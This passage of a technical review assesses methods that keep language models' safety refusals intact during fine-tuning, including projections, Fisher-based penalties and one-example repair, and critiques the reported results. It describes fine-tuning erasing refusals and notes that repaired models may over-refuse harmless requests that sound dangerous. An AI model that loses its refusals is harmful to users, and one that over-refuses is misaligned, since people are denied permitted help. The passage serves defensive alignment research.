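| 50% | 5.06 | 37.76 |

Freezing 1% of the entries works as well as freezing 10%, and freezing 30% is slightly worse than either. The rotation may concentrate safety so well that the top 1% of entries contains nearly all of it. Alternatively, much of the benefit may come from the rotation itself rather than from freezing. Adam scales each coordinate separately, so training in rotated coordinates follows a different path even when every entry is free to move. The ablation doesn't include a run that rotated the weights and froze nothing, which would distinguish these explanations. It also lacks a run that froze random entries.

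Attack success also tends to be higher in runs with higher accuracy, so the differences between settings may partly reflect how much the model learned. The rotated run with 30% frozen and the run in ordinary coordinates both reached 40.41% accuracy. Attack success was 8.07% in the rotated run and 9.17% in the other, a difference of only 1.1 points.

WSR-Tune could also rotate the outputs of each layer, but the choice of rotation is arbitrary because it contains no information about safety. Two alternatives to the default output rotation gave attack success rates of 8.21% and 8.38%, compared with 6.90% for the default. Computing U from half of the safety examples gave 8.79%, while using a quarter of them gave 6.08%. Differences of this size are hard to separate from chance because all the runs used one random seed.

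The rotation makes the frozen entries somewhat more specific to safety. Kim and colleagues measured the share of the squared size of a layer's inputs that fell on these entries, using examples that had played no part in choosing them. In ordinary coordinates, the share was 32% on safety examples and 29% on maths problems. After rotation, the shares were 53% and 36%, so the gap was wider, but the frozen entries still covered over a third of what the maths task uses.

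### A penalty on activations in guard models

A guard model is a classifier that screens requests sent to another model. Companies may fine-tune guard models for their own field, and this can damage them just as it damages chat models. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, trained three guard models on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples with rank-8 LoRA. They then tried to prevent the damage with a penalty on activations and no other constraint on the weights.

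They recorded the activations at the last token of 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, with some repeats, at several of the later layers. To find the important directions, they subtracted each group's mean, added scaled-up copies of the difference between the two means, and took the 32 leading directions of the result. This gives heavy weight to the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. The penalty is

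λ · average of ‖F̂ ⊙ Uᵀ(h − h₀)‖²

where h and h₀ are the current and original activations, the columns of U are the 32 directions, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The vector F̂ gives each direction its own weight. The strength λ rises when the gradients of the task loss and the penalty point in opposing directions, and falls when they agree.

Hossain and colleagues call F̂ a Fisher weight, but they compute it as the average squared activation along each direction. This calculation uses no gradients, so F̂ measures how active a direction is, not how sensitive the model's output is to it.

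They tested each model on 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to sort the replies into refusals, compliance and ambiguous replies.

| Model | Refusals, original (%) | Refusals, fine-tuned (%) | Refusals, with penalty (%) | Ambiguous, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85 | 0 | 75 | 100 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 75 |
| WildGuard | 35 | 5 | 20 | 90 |

The most striking result is for Granite Guardian, which refused 17 of the 20 prompts before fine-tuning on harmless data and none afterward. When fine-tuned with the penalty, it refused 15. Without the penalty, it gave ambiguous replies to all 20 prompts rather than complying with them, which is still a failure for a guard model.

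The LlamaGuard-3 run may have failed numerically. After fine-tuning, the separation between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts, the distance between their averages, and the similarity to the original activations were all exactly 0.00, as one would expect if the recorded activations were all zero. The other two models changed much less. Refusal keywords are also a poor test of a guard model, which normally answers with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". LlamaGuard-3 "refused" only one prompt in 20 before fine-tuning.

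A larger test on WildGuard, with another model as judge, is more convincing. The attack success rate on four sets of harmful requests was 9.2% before fine-tuning, 17.1% after fine-tuning without the penalty, and 3.6% after fine-tuning with it. Hossain and colleagues do not report how well the models learned the new task or how an unweighted penalty would perform, so the benefit of choosing and weighting directions is unknown.

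Keeping activations in place may not be enough to preserve refusals. In the SaLoRA paper, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of the original Llama-2-7B-Chat. It recognised harmful content over 10 points less accurately after LoRA training, and they concluded that refusals failed because the activations had changed. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained new classifiers after fine-tuning three models on 300 harmful examples. In the late layers, these classifiers ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 97% of the time, although the models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests. So harmful training, like the harmless training that Cao and colleagues studied, left the information about which requests were harmful in place, even if its form had changed.

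*When Safety Routing Breaks* finds that after harmless fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grows through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal starts growing earlier and ends up stronger. A penalty that perfectly preserved the model's recognition of harm, but nothing else, might therefore not stop it from answering a harmful request. Input-side projectors such as GuardSpace's avoid this problem on the sampled prompts if they cover every trained layer, because they also preserve the later computation that turns recognition into refusal.

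### What the sampled prompts leave unprotected

All of these methods protect only the behaviour that the sampled prompts elicit. When a new harmful prompt gives a layer some input x, the constraint fixes the layer's response to Px, the part of x inside the protected directions, but training can change its response to the remainder, (I − P)x, in any way. If a type of harmful request depends on input directions that never appeared in the sample, the constraint does not protect the model's refusals of those requests.

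How serious this is depends on how much different harmful prompts have in common. Zhang and colleagues built GuardSpace's projector from hateful prompts about gender, race and religion, then tested the model on prompts about disability. After maths training, 0.59% of replies were unsafe, the same as before training, compared with 34.41% with plain LoRA. However, all the prompts came from one dataset, ToxiGen, so they probably shared a style and a broad type of harm.

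GuardSpace's protection mostly carried over to three other sets of harmful prompts, with an average of 8.4% unsafe replies, against 7.0% for the original model and 57.0% with plain LoRA. Activations still moved on harmful prompts from outside the sample, by an average distance of 1.74 with GuardSpace and 9.71 with plain LoRA.

With Hossain and colleagues' penalty, WildGuard's attack success rate on requests about physical harm was 10%, compared with 0% both before and after ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute the increase to the small number of such prompts in their sample. However, the category seems to have had only about ten test prompts, so a single reply may account for the increase.

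The sample also has to cover the tokens of the model's reply. GuardSpace records inputs on harmful prompts without the replies. At best this preserves the first word of the reply, because each word the model then writes creates new inputs that the constraint doesn't cover. Tian and colleagues found that a refusal can fail after it has begun. After they fine-tuned a coding model on harmful examples, 32 of their test requests still had a probability above 90% of starting with a refusal, but in 22 of those cases the model began to refuse and then produced harmful content. Recording inputs over the whole refusal, as WSR-Tune and SaLoRA do, at least includes those later words in the sample.

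## Estimating directions from gradients and Fisher information

Activations show which inputs a layer receives on harmful prompts, but a large input may have nothing to do with whether the model refuses. Gradients measure the effect of the weights on refusal directly. A developer gives the reference model a harmful prompt with a refusal, and computes how much the refusal's log-probability would change with a small change to each weight. Repeating this for a few hundred prompts produces a set of gradients, each with one entry per weight. The developer then looks for a few directions that account for most of the gradients, and protects those directions.

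### From gradients to directions

The simplest summary is the average gradient, but gradients from different prompts can cancel. Suppose one prompt has the gradient (1, 0) and another has (−1, 0). Their average is zero, although the first weight matters for both prompts. The Fisher matrix F averages ggᵀ, where g is the gradient for one prompt. Since g and −g contribute equally to this average, the first weight's diagonal entry is 1.

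Strictly, F requires answers sampled from the model, but most safety papers use fixed refusals from a dataset, which gives the "empirical Fisher". The difference matters when the model refuses confidently. In the earlier one-weight model, where the weight is the log-odds of refusing and p is the probability of refusal, F is p(1 − p). A refusal has the gradient 1 − p, so using only refusals gives (1 − p)², which is much smaller than F when p is close to 1.

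| Probability of refusal | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher, refusals only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

The prompts that the model refuses most firmly therefore hardly count, and the ones it only just refuses dominate the estimate.

If F has eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, the estimated damage from an update Δ is ½Σλᵢ(vᵢᵀΔ)². *When Safety Routing Breaks*, which uses an empirical Fisher on refusals, concludes that the loss of refusals depends on the size of the leading eigenvalues and on how far fine-tuning moves the weights along the corresponding eigenvectors. If a projection blocks all movement along the k directions with the largest eigenvalues, the remaining estimated damage is at most ½λₖ₊₁‖Δ‖². The projection therefore protects well only if λₖ₊₁ is small and the quadratic approximation holds.

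### What the full matrix would cost, and the substitutes

Storing the full F for a model with 7 billion weights would take over a billion 80 GB GPUs, even at two bytes per entry. Finding all its eigenvectors would take on the order of n³ operations, or about 11 million years at 10¹⁵ operations a second. A single eigenvector takes 14 GB, as much as the model itself.

Treating each weight matrix separately removes most of the entries in the Fisher information matrix F but ignores interactions between layers. The block of F for a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix still has 281 trillion entries, so developers have to approximate that too.

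| Estimate for one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Numbers stored | What it loses, besides links between matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Full block | 281 trillion | Nothing |
| Diagonal | 16.8 million | Directions that combine weights |
| Kronecker factors | 33.6 million | Which inputs go with which outputs |
| 500 stored gradients | 8.4 billion | Whatever the 500 examples miss |
| The same, randomly projected to 4,096 numbers each | 2 million | The weight directions themselves, at first |
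| 500 gradients of a rank-16 LoRA module | 66 million | Changes that LoRA can't make |

Elastic weight consolidation uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix F, which gives each weight a separate score. Suppose refusals depend only on the sum of two weights, so that every gradient is (1, 1) or its negative. Then every entry of F is 1. The full matrix gives the update Δ = (1, 1) a penalty ΔᵀFΔ of 4, and gives (1, −1) a penalty of 0 because the sum doesn't change. The diagonal, (1, 1), gives both updates a penalty of 2, as a uniform penalty would. Freezing one of the weights doesn't help either, since the other can still change the sum. The error grows with the number of weights involved. If refusals depend on the sum of 1,000 weights, the diagonal underestimates sensitivity along that direction by a factor of 1,000.

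Kronecker factoring keeps some of these combinations. It stores the average of xxᵀ for the layer's inputs x and the average of δδᵀ for the output sensitivities δ, and treats the two as independent. *Learning in the Fisher Subspace* (2026) uses these factors to score each candidate rank-one change uvᵀ as (average of (uᵀδ)²) × (average of (vᵀx)²), then starts LoRA from the directions with the lowest scores. GuardSpace, described earlier, uses only the input factor.

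Kronecker factoring treats x and δ as independent, which can be a poor assumption. Suppose half of a layer's tokens have x = δ = (1, 0) and the other half have x = δ = (0, 1). The weight from the first input to the first output has a true score of ½, and the weight from the second input to the first output has a true score of zero. Kronecker factoring gives both weights a score of ¼.

Storing the gradients themselves gives the empirical Fisher, F, exactly. If the N gradients are the columns of G, then GGᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the much smaller N by N matrix GᵀG, and the corresponding eigenvectors of GGᵀ are linear combinations of the gradients. However, N gradients span at most N directions. With 500 examples, the sensitivity estimated from F is therefore zero for at least 99.99% of the directions in a full weight matrix, whatever their real effect.

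Random projection compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. If each gradient is compressed to 4,096 numbers, the error in their inner products is about 1.6% of the product of the gradients' lengths. That is accurate enough to estimate the large eigenvalues, as Springer and colleagues did. To build a constraint from the result, a developer needs a second pass over the examples to reconstruct the eigenvectors in weight space.

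### AlignGuard-LoRA

AlignGuard-LoRA turns the Fisher estimate into a set of training penalties. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, take the m leading eigenvectors of F as the columns of U, set P = UUᵀ, and split each LoRA update into

ΔW_A = PΔW and ΔW_T = (I − P)ΔW

They call these the alignment-critical part and the task-specific part. Training then minimises

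L_task + λ_A‖F^½ΔW_A‖² + λ_T‖H^½ΔW_T‖² + λ_C · (collision term)

The Fisher penalty is the sensitivity-weighted penalty described earlier, applied only to ΔW_A. The task penalty uses an optional matrix H to stabilise the rest of the update. If H is the identity, the task penalty treats all directions outside the sensitive subspace equally, so the method adds a selective penalty to a uniform one.

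The collision term discourages the two parts, ΔW_A and ΔW_T, from interfering. One half penalises changes to the same coordinates, and the other encourages the parts to point in different directions. The split already makes the parts perpendicular, so a penalty on their ordinary angle would have no effect. Perpendicular parts can still overlap in coordinates. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular but change the same two weights.

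The main difficulty is that Das and colleagues define F with the gradient of the *task* loss, and describe a larger eigenvalue as a sign of higher task relevance. The leading eigenvectors of this F are the directions that the new task is most sensitive to. Penalising changes along them could still protect refusals if refusals depend on some of the same directions, but it would also directly restrict what fine-tuning is meant to teach. A developer who wants a safety subspace should compute F on refusals.

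Das and colleagues tested the link to safety by projecting LoRA updates onto the eigenvectors. They found that even small components along the leading eigenvectors noticeably reduced refusals. The directions are therefore relevant to safety, but this result doesn't show that they are specific to it.

The main tests used Llama 3 and a new benchmark, DriftCheck, which has 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful one-line prompts. AlignGuard-LoRA reduced the loss of alignment by up to 50% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and its average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, stayed within a few points of full fine-tuning. In the ablation, results improved each time Das and colleagues added a component, first the Fisher penalty, then the task penalty, then the collision term. But the ablation measured task accuracy and F1, so it doesn't show which component preserves refusals. Das and colleagues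 acknowledge that the method is sensitive to the penalty strengths, the number of protected directions and the balance within the collision term.

The AlignGuard-LoRA paper also fits a power law to the rise in a 13-billion-parameter model's loss on pretraining text as the model trains on more data from a new domain. When the new domain was scientific papers, AlignGuard-LoRA lowered the error of this fit from 0.48 to 0.31, which the paper interprets as more controlled forgetting. But a smaller error only means that the power law fits the rise in loss more closely, which could happen even if the model forgets a lot. The smaller fitted coefficients in the paper are better evidence of reduced forgetting.

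### Safety-preserving fine-tuning

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, report that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace while task gradients cover a much wider one, and that the two kinds of gradient often point in opposing directions. They also find that a single example is enough to estimate the main safety direction. During training, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF) therefore removes the components of the task gradient that conflict with the safety subspace.

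This rule is looser than the projections described earlier because it corrects only task gradients that conflict with the safety gradient. If the safety gradient is (−1, 0), raising the first weight makes refusals more likely. A task gradient of (2, 1) would lower both weights and make refusals less likely, so the rule reduces it to (0, 1). A task gradient of (−2, 1) would raise the first weight and needs no correction. Training can therefore still move along a protected direction if that makes the model more likely to refuse, and the model could end up refusing too much. *SafeGrad* (2025) uses similar gradient surgery with a KL-based safety loss.

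Zhang and colleagues prove that SPF still converges on the new task and keeps safety drift within a bound. The usual argument for such a bound runs as follows:

1. After the correction, a gradient step of length s doesn't raise the safety loss to first order.
2. The remaining increase comes from curvature, and is at most ½ℓs², where ℓ is the largest curvature of the safety loss.
3. Over T steps of that length, the total increase is at most ½ℓTs².

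Halving the step length and doubling the number of steps halves the bound. But this argument requires a fresh safety gradient at every step, and it fails if Adam rescales the corrected gradient. The constant ℓ may also be large. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, updates that satisfied a first-order constraint exactly still erased over 90% of the old answers.

In tests, SPF preserved task performance and recovered nearly all of the original safety, including after fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data. It also remained effective under long training and against jailbreaks that adapt to the model. Since SPF can work from one example, the estimate takes very little compute.

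### Restoring refusals with one example

Many of the same researchers also used the low-rank gradient for repair. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) take a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests and train it for ten passes on a single harmful question paired with a refusal. They choose this example from 256 candidates to bring the model's answers closer to the original model's on harmful prompts while keeping them close to the fine-tuned model's on task prompts. The chosen question is about how to bypass system security checks.

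The table shows attack success after training on a database-query task, alone or mixed with 100 harmful examples.

| Model and data | Original (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Repaired (%) | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, clean | 1.5 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mixed | 1.5 | 96.7 | 0.0 | 97.3 | 97.1 |
| Mistral-7B, mixed | 23.6 | 98.2 | 17.0 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
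| Qwen2.5-7B, mixed | 12.1 | 99.4 | 10.3 | 99.1 | 99.1 |

The repair took about a minute of GPU time on Llama-2-7B-Chat. It also reduced attack success on GPT-4.1 from 12.4% to zero through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which required at least ten examples. General knowledge and chat quality barely changed in either model.

After the repair, all three models in the table refused more harmful requests than they did originally, so the repair does more than undo the damage. Zhang and colleagues' tests of general ability don't include harmless requests that sound dangerous, which such a model might wrongly refuse.

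The choice of example matters. On a Llama-2 model with an attack success rate of 95.2%, two general refusals brought the rate to zero, but a refusal about malware left it at 16.4% and one about financial advice at 15.2%. More examples added little safety and began to reduce task performance.

### What "fewer than 20 directions" means

To explain the result, Zhang and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the gradient of one safety example in each weight matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 20 largest components contained 92% of the gradient's squared size, and in Llama-2 they contained 86%. They then built a repair without further training, by adding only those components to the weights:

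ΔW = −αη Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, summed over the k largest

Here η is the learning rate and α sets the strength of the correction. With k = 20, the correction restored safety to its level before the harmful fine-tuning.

The 20 is the rank of the change in each matrix. Llama-2-7B has 224 matrices of the kinds analysed, so correcting all of them would add 4,480 rank-one components. But these components have fixed proportions and only α varies, so the repair moves the weights along a single direction in the full weight space.

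The low rank is also less surprising for short examples. A gradient from one example is a sum of one δxᵀ term per token, so its rank can't exceed the number of tokens, which may be only 40 or so for a short question and refusal. A harmless example of the same length would also give a low-rank gradient, so we would have to compare the two spectra to tell whether any of the structure is specific to safety.

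Zhang and colleagues offer better evidence by comparing the single example's gradient with the average over the whole safety set. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the general refusals scored from 0.75 to 0.94 across four models. These scores are stronger evidence if the comparison keeps few directions. Random directions would score about 0.005 if it keeps 20 of 4,096 from the average gradient, but about 0.9 if it keeps 3,700.

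They also prove that the number of repair steps depends on the effective rank of the safety loss's curvature, not on the number of weights. In experiments, Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes. The proof assumes that this curvature has low effective rank, but the evidence for this assumption is the gradient's spectrum, which is a different quantity.

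### Why restoring is easier than protecting

Repairing refusals requires only one direction that makes them more likely, but protecting them requires blocking every direction in which training could make them less likely, and there may be many more of these.

Suppose a model's log-odds of refusing are 3 + x − y², where x and y are weights that both start at 0, so it refuses 95% of the time. The gradient there is (1, 0). The Fisher information F is also zero for y because it is computed from the same gradients. A developer who relies on either estimate would protect x and leave y free. If training on the new task then moves y to 2.5 while x stays at 0, the log-odds fall to −3.25 and the model refuses only 4% of the time. Raising x by 6.25 would restore the original refusal rate, even though holding x fixed did not prevent the drop.

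*Safety Anchor* (2026) provides evidence that real models have this kind of freedom. In its stress test, training restored harmful abilities while the model's internal representations moved less than they did during harmless fine-tuning. The optimiser could use redundant weights to produce the harmful behaviour in another way.

Repair may instead be easy because fine-tuning leaves most of the safety machinery in place. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss landscape on harmful content, and suggests that safety behaviour moves to less influential regions of weight space instead of disappearing. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that damaged models still recognise harmful requests. If only the link from recognition to refusal has weakened, a small correction can restore it. But a developer can learn little from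 this about how many weight changes could weaken the link.

Ponkshe et al. (2026) raise a further problem in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They find that the subspaces that amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour.

### SafeAnchor: protecting a few directions over several tasks

The best test of whether protecting a few gradient directions works comes from Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code, with 5,000 examples for each. SafeAnchor does the following:

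1. Compute the empirical Fisher matrix of each LoRA module on 500 examples, and keep enough eigenvectors to cover 90% of the total.
2. During training, remove the task gradient's component along those directions, less strictly in modules where F is small.
3. Add a KL penalty on the same safety examples.
4. After each task, test 200 harmful prompts, and retrain briefly on safety data if safety has fallen by more than 5%.
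5. Recompute the directions on the new model and merge them with the old ones.

A rank-16 module for an attention matrix has 131,072 trainable parameters, and about eight eigenvectors were enough on average. When random training data replaced the safety examples, the spectrum was nearly flat, so the concentration isn't just an effect of using 500 examples.

The safety score is the average of a refusal rate, a truthfulness score and a score for lack of bias. The results are averages over five seeds.

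| Method | Safety | Average score on the three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 | 57.8 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| Strict projection only | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Relaxed projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Relaxed projection and KL penalty | 83.7 | 61.1 |
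| Full SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Most of the method's effect comes from projection. Guo and colleagues did not run a matched control with random directions, but its result is fairly predictable. Eight random directions out of 131,072 would contain about 0.006% of a typical gradient's squared length, so blocking them should change almost nothing. If the 36-point improvement from strict projection is real, it must depend on which directions Guo and colleagues chose.

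Those directions evidently affect more than safety, though. Strict projection also lowered task scores by 4.4 points, far more than blocking eight irrelevant directions would. The 500 examples included harmless questions with helpful answers, so some of the eigenvectors probably concern helpfulness in general. Relaxing the projection improved both safety and task scores, which is odd if movement along these directions destroys safety. Forcing the task to use other directions may also do damage.

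Adding the KL penalty to projection gains only 1.3 points, but Guo and colleagues didn't test the penalty without projection. That comparison would be especially useful because a KL penalty on harmful prompts approximates a Fisher constraint without any eigenvectors, so it might achieve much of the gain alone. The absolute scores also warrant some caution. Even if the other two scores are perfect, an average of 91.4 requires a truthfulness score of at least 74, which is high for a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023.

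Computing the directions took about 12 minutes per task, and the whole procedure took about 1.3 times as long as plain LoRA. Estimating F from 100 examples instead of 500 lowered the safety score by only 2.1 points. Keeping 95% of the total instead of 90% raised the safety score to 85.9 but lowered the task score to 59.8.

Safety still fell by about two points per task, to 81.6 after two further tasks, finance and science. The protected directions also changed, with an average cosine similarity between 0.87 and 0.91 from one stage to the next. Guo and colleagues found that safety ended 5.1 points lower when they never updated the directions.

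Their merging rule compromises between old and new directions. When the two have a cosine of 0.91, the direction halfway between them accounts for 95.5% of their combined squared size, so a 90% cutoff keeps only that direction. This explains why the number of protected directions stays near eight. However, the merged direction is about 12° from both the old and the new one, which was enough to cancel the benefit of selectivity in the earlier two-weight example.

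## Protecting general ability while training for safety

Training a capable model to be safer reverses the problem that SafeAnchor addresses, because the directions to protect are those that carry maths, coding and general knowledge. Most of the uniform remedies that Lin and colleagues tested preserved more ability only when they also reduced reward. A selective constraint could therefore help a lot here, but it would have to protect much more than one behaviour.

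### An early attempt with elastic weight consolidation

In *Hybrid Alignment Training for Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) aimed to keep LLaMA2 models following instructions while teaching them which answers people prefer. They split the data for each goal into parts and alternated between the two goals, one part at a time. In each phase, a penalty similar to elastic weight consolidation kept the weights close to their values after training on the other goal.

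Estimating the Fisher information would have taken too much compute, so they used past movement instead. A block of weights counts as important if the earlier training changed it a lot. If Cᵢ is the mean squared change in block i, its importance is

Fᵢ = F_max · exp(Cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Cⱼ)

As written, this formula gives every block nearly the same importance. If training typically changes a weight by 0.001, Cᵢ is 0.000001 and exp(Cᵢ) is 1.000001. A block that moved ten times as far would get an importance only 0.01% higher. The penalty is then close to a uniform penalty on distance from a recent checkpoint.

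The penalty still seemed to help. On 200 dialogue instructions, GPT-4 preferred the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to the reference answers 60.10% of the time with the penalty and 54.75% without it, a gap of about 11 instructions. On summarisation, the penalty had a win rate of 72.52%, compared with 64.79% for freezing the most important weights. Wang and colleagues tried values of F_max from 1 to 200 and found that 50 worked best. They tested only summarisation and dialogue, so their results are weak evidence about maths or code.

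### Null-space constrained policy optimisation

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, ICLR 2026) introduces NSPO, a method that estimates the protected directions from data. NSPO uses the covariance method described earlier, but records each layer's inputs K on 1,000 examples of common-sense instructions, school maths and code instead of on harmful prompts. It protects the eigenvectors of KKᵀ with eigenvalues above 0.0005 and uses the others as the columns of Û. During training on safety data, it multiplies each layer's gradient on the right by ÛÛᵀ.

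The training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, scored the answers, and the prompts were 11,000 examples from a public safety dataset. NSPO drops GRPO's usual KL penalty, which Niu and colleagues argue would pull the model back towards its less safe starting point.

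They prove that the projected gradient still improves safety to first order, because its inner product with the full gradient g is ‖gÛ‖², which can't be negative. If almost all of the safety gradient lies in the protected directions, though, this product is close to zero and the model learns very little. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, uses a similar overlap in the model's internal representations, defining the tax rate as the squared projection of the safety direction onto the capability subspace. At a rate of 0.3, removing the overlap would shorten a safety vector of length one to √0.7, or about 84% of its original length.

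### What the guarantee covers

As with GuardSpace, the layers keep their old outputs on the sampled text only if every trained matrix has a projector. The proof covers only linear layers, so the embeddings and normalisation weights would also have to stay fixed.

The eigenvalues of the free directions must also be negligible. In the paper, KKᵀ is a sum over tokens, but with a sum over 1,000 examples, rounding errors alone would probably push nearly every eigenvalue above 0.0005, so the threshold presumably applies to an average. If so, the average squared change in a layer's output on the sampled tokens is at most 0.0005‖ΔW‖². This limits the damage but doesn't rule it out, and doubling the length of the update quadruples the squared change allowed.

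The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, so it doesn't rule out the leak that Adam causes when a developer projects only the gradient. Weight decay matters much less, because at NSPO's settings it shrinks the weights by only a hundred-millionth per step.

For a prompt outside the sample, the constraint covers only the part of each input that lies in the protected directions. Niu and colleagues varied the sample on Qwen2.5-7B to see how much this matters. The model scored 83.17% on GSM8K, a school maths test, with a projector built from code alone, 82.94% with one built from maths alone, and 81.65% before safety training. Raising the eigenvalue threshold a hundredfold, to 0.05, changed the average of the seven ability scores by only 0.2 points.

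Code can replace maths in the sample, which is reassuring, especially since GSM8K supplied both part of the usual sample and one of the tests. Perhaps all ordinary text uses much the same input directions. But the scores would also look like this if safety training did little harm to Qwen's maths anyway. Testing a random projector that leaves the same number of directions free would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiments don't include one.

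### What NSPO gained and lost

Niu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then tested them on seven safety tests and seven ability tests. The safety figures in the table are attack success rates, so lower is better. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older model.

| Test (%) | Llama3, before | Llama3, after | Qwen2.5, before | Qwen2.5, after |
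|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (safety) | 7.50 | 0.18 | 13.83 | 0.50 |
| SORRY-Bench (safety) | 34.15 | 16.81 | 41.88 | 19.54 |
| Average of seven safety tests | 7.7 | 3.1 | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.79 | 63.64 | 71.71 | 71.74 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 75.44 | 76.42 | 81.65 | 81.96 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 27.55 | 27.10 | 74.80 | 75.05 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 5.70 | 5.00 | 37.80 | 39.00 |
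| LiveCodeBench (code) | 13.37 | 13.43 | 24.07 | 24.05 |
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 96.15 | 93.23 | 94.35 | 94.33 |

Both models became much safer. Qwen lost almost no general ability, while Llama lost 2.9 points on AlpacaEval and 0.7 points on OlympiadBench, an eighth of its low OlympiadBench score.

The Llama result is more informative than the Qwen result because training on safety labels alone reduced Llama's ability more. Niu and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Llama's GSM8K score fell by 12.9 points, while Qwen's fell by only 1.0. Of the other methods compared with NSPO, BFPO, which trains on helpfulness and safety data together, was the best at preserving ability. It preserved Llama's abilities slightly better than NSPO did, but only reduced average attack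 success from 7.7% to 6.7%.

### Projection against a KL penalty

Niu and colleagues also compared three versions of the same training run. GRPO without a KL penalty made the model safe but damaged its general ability. Adding the penalty preserved that ability but made the model substantially less safe. Replacing the penalty with the projection made the model safe and preserved its general ability.

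This is the most direct comparison of a selective and a uniform constraint in safety training, but it tests only one strength of the KL penalty. The main text gives that strength as 0.1, but the appendix gives 0.001. At 0.001, one extra point of reward would multiply the odds of an answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰ under the standard objective, so the penalty would barely constrain the model. The loss of safety therefore suggests the real value was 0.1.

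A weaker KL penalty might have kept most of the ability and most of the safety. Kaczér and colleagues found large differences between strengths of 0.03 and 0.1 in their own experiments, so testing one strength can't show that a KL penalty is worse at every strength. That would require testing several strengths and plotting safety against ability for each.

The two constraints also used different data. GRPO measures its KL penalty on the training prompts, which here are the safety prompts, where the developer wants the answers to change. NSPO used 1,000 general examples. A fairer comparison would apply the KL penalty to those same examples and not to the safety prompts. If this did as well as NSPO, the benefit would come from the choice of prompts, and the projection would add only speed.

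A training step on Llama took 84.8 seconds with NSPO, 108.5 with the KL penalty and 81.2 with neither. NSPO is faster than the KL penalty because its projection doesn't need a reference model to score every answer, but it used about 1.6 GB more memory.

Niu and colleagues report that NSPO moved Qwen's weights further than either version of GRPO did. If so, a penalty on weight distance would have ranked the three runs in the wrong order and penalized the best one most. But they judged distance from t-SNE plots, which reduce many dimensions to two and keep neighbours together without preserving distances. For Llama, they say only that the weights moved differently. The length of Δ would have been easy to compute and much more convincing.

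A larger movement is at least plausible because, although projection can only shorten a gradient, Adam largely cancels out the gradient's size, so a shortened gradient can still produce a full-sized step. In the same kind of plot, Qwen's internal states on general prompts moved about as much under NSPO as under GRPO with the KL penalty. An exact constraint would have kept those states unchanged on the sampled text, so either the constraint was not exact or the prompts in the plot fell partly outside the protected directions.

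### Protecting two gradient directions

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* protects far fewer directions. Its method, OGPSA, computes one gradient over the whole model for each of two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about truthfulness, with up to 200 examples each. It makes these two gradients perpendicular and removes the components along them from every safety gradient. OGPSA recomputes the two gradients every few steps, whereas NSPO computes its projector once.

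The table shows the results of supervised safety training followed by DPO. StrongReject measures safety, and IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions. Higher scores are better on both.

| Method | Llama3.1-8B, StrongReject | Llama3.1-8B, IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B, StrongReject | Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.59 | 67.28 | 44.83 | 64.33 |
| Ordinary safety training | 99.87 | 43.25 | 95.53 | 51.94 |
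| Averaged with the original weights | 83.29 | 62.11 | 73.44 | 60.44 |
| LoRA | 99.93 | 16.82 | 100.00 | 29.39 |
| General data mixed in | 75.73 | 59.15 | 73.16 | 56.93 |
| OGPSA | 94.48 | 57.67 | 97.14 | 63.96 |

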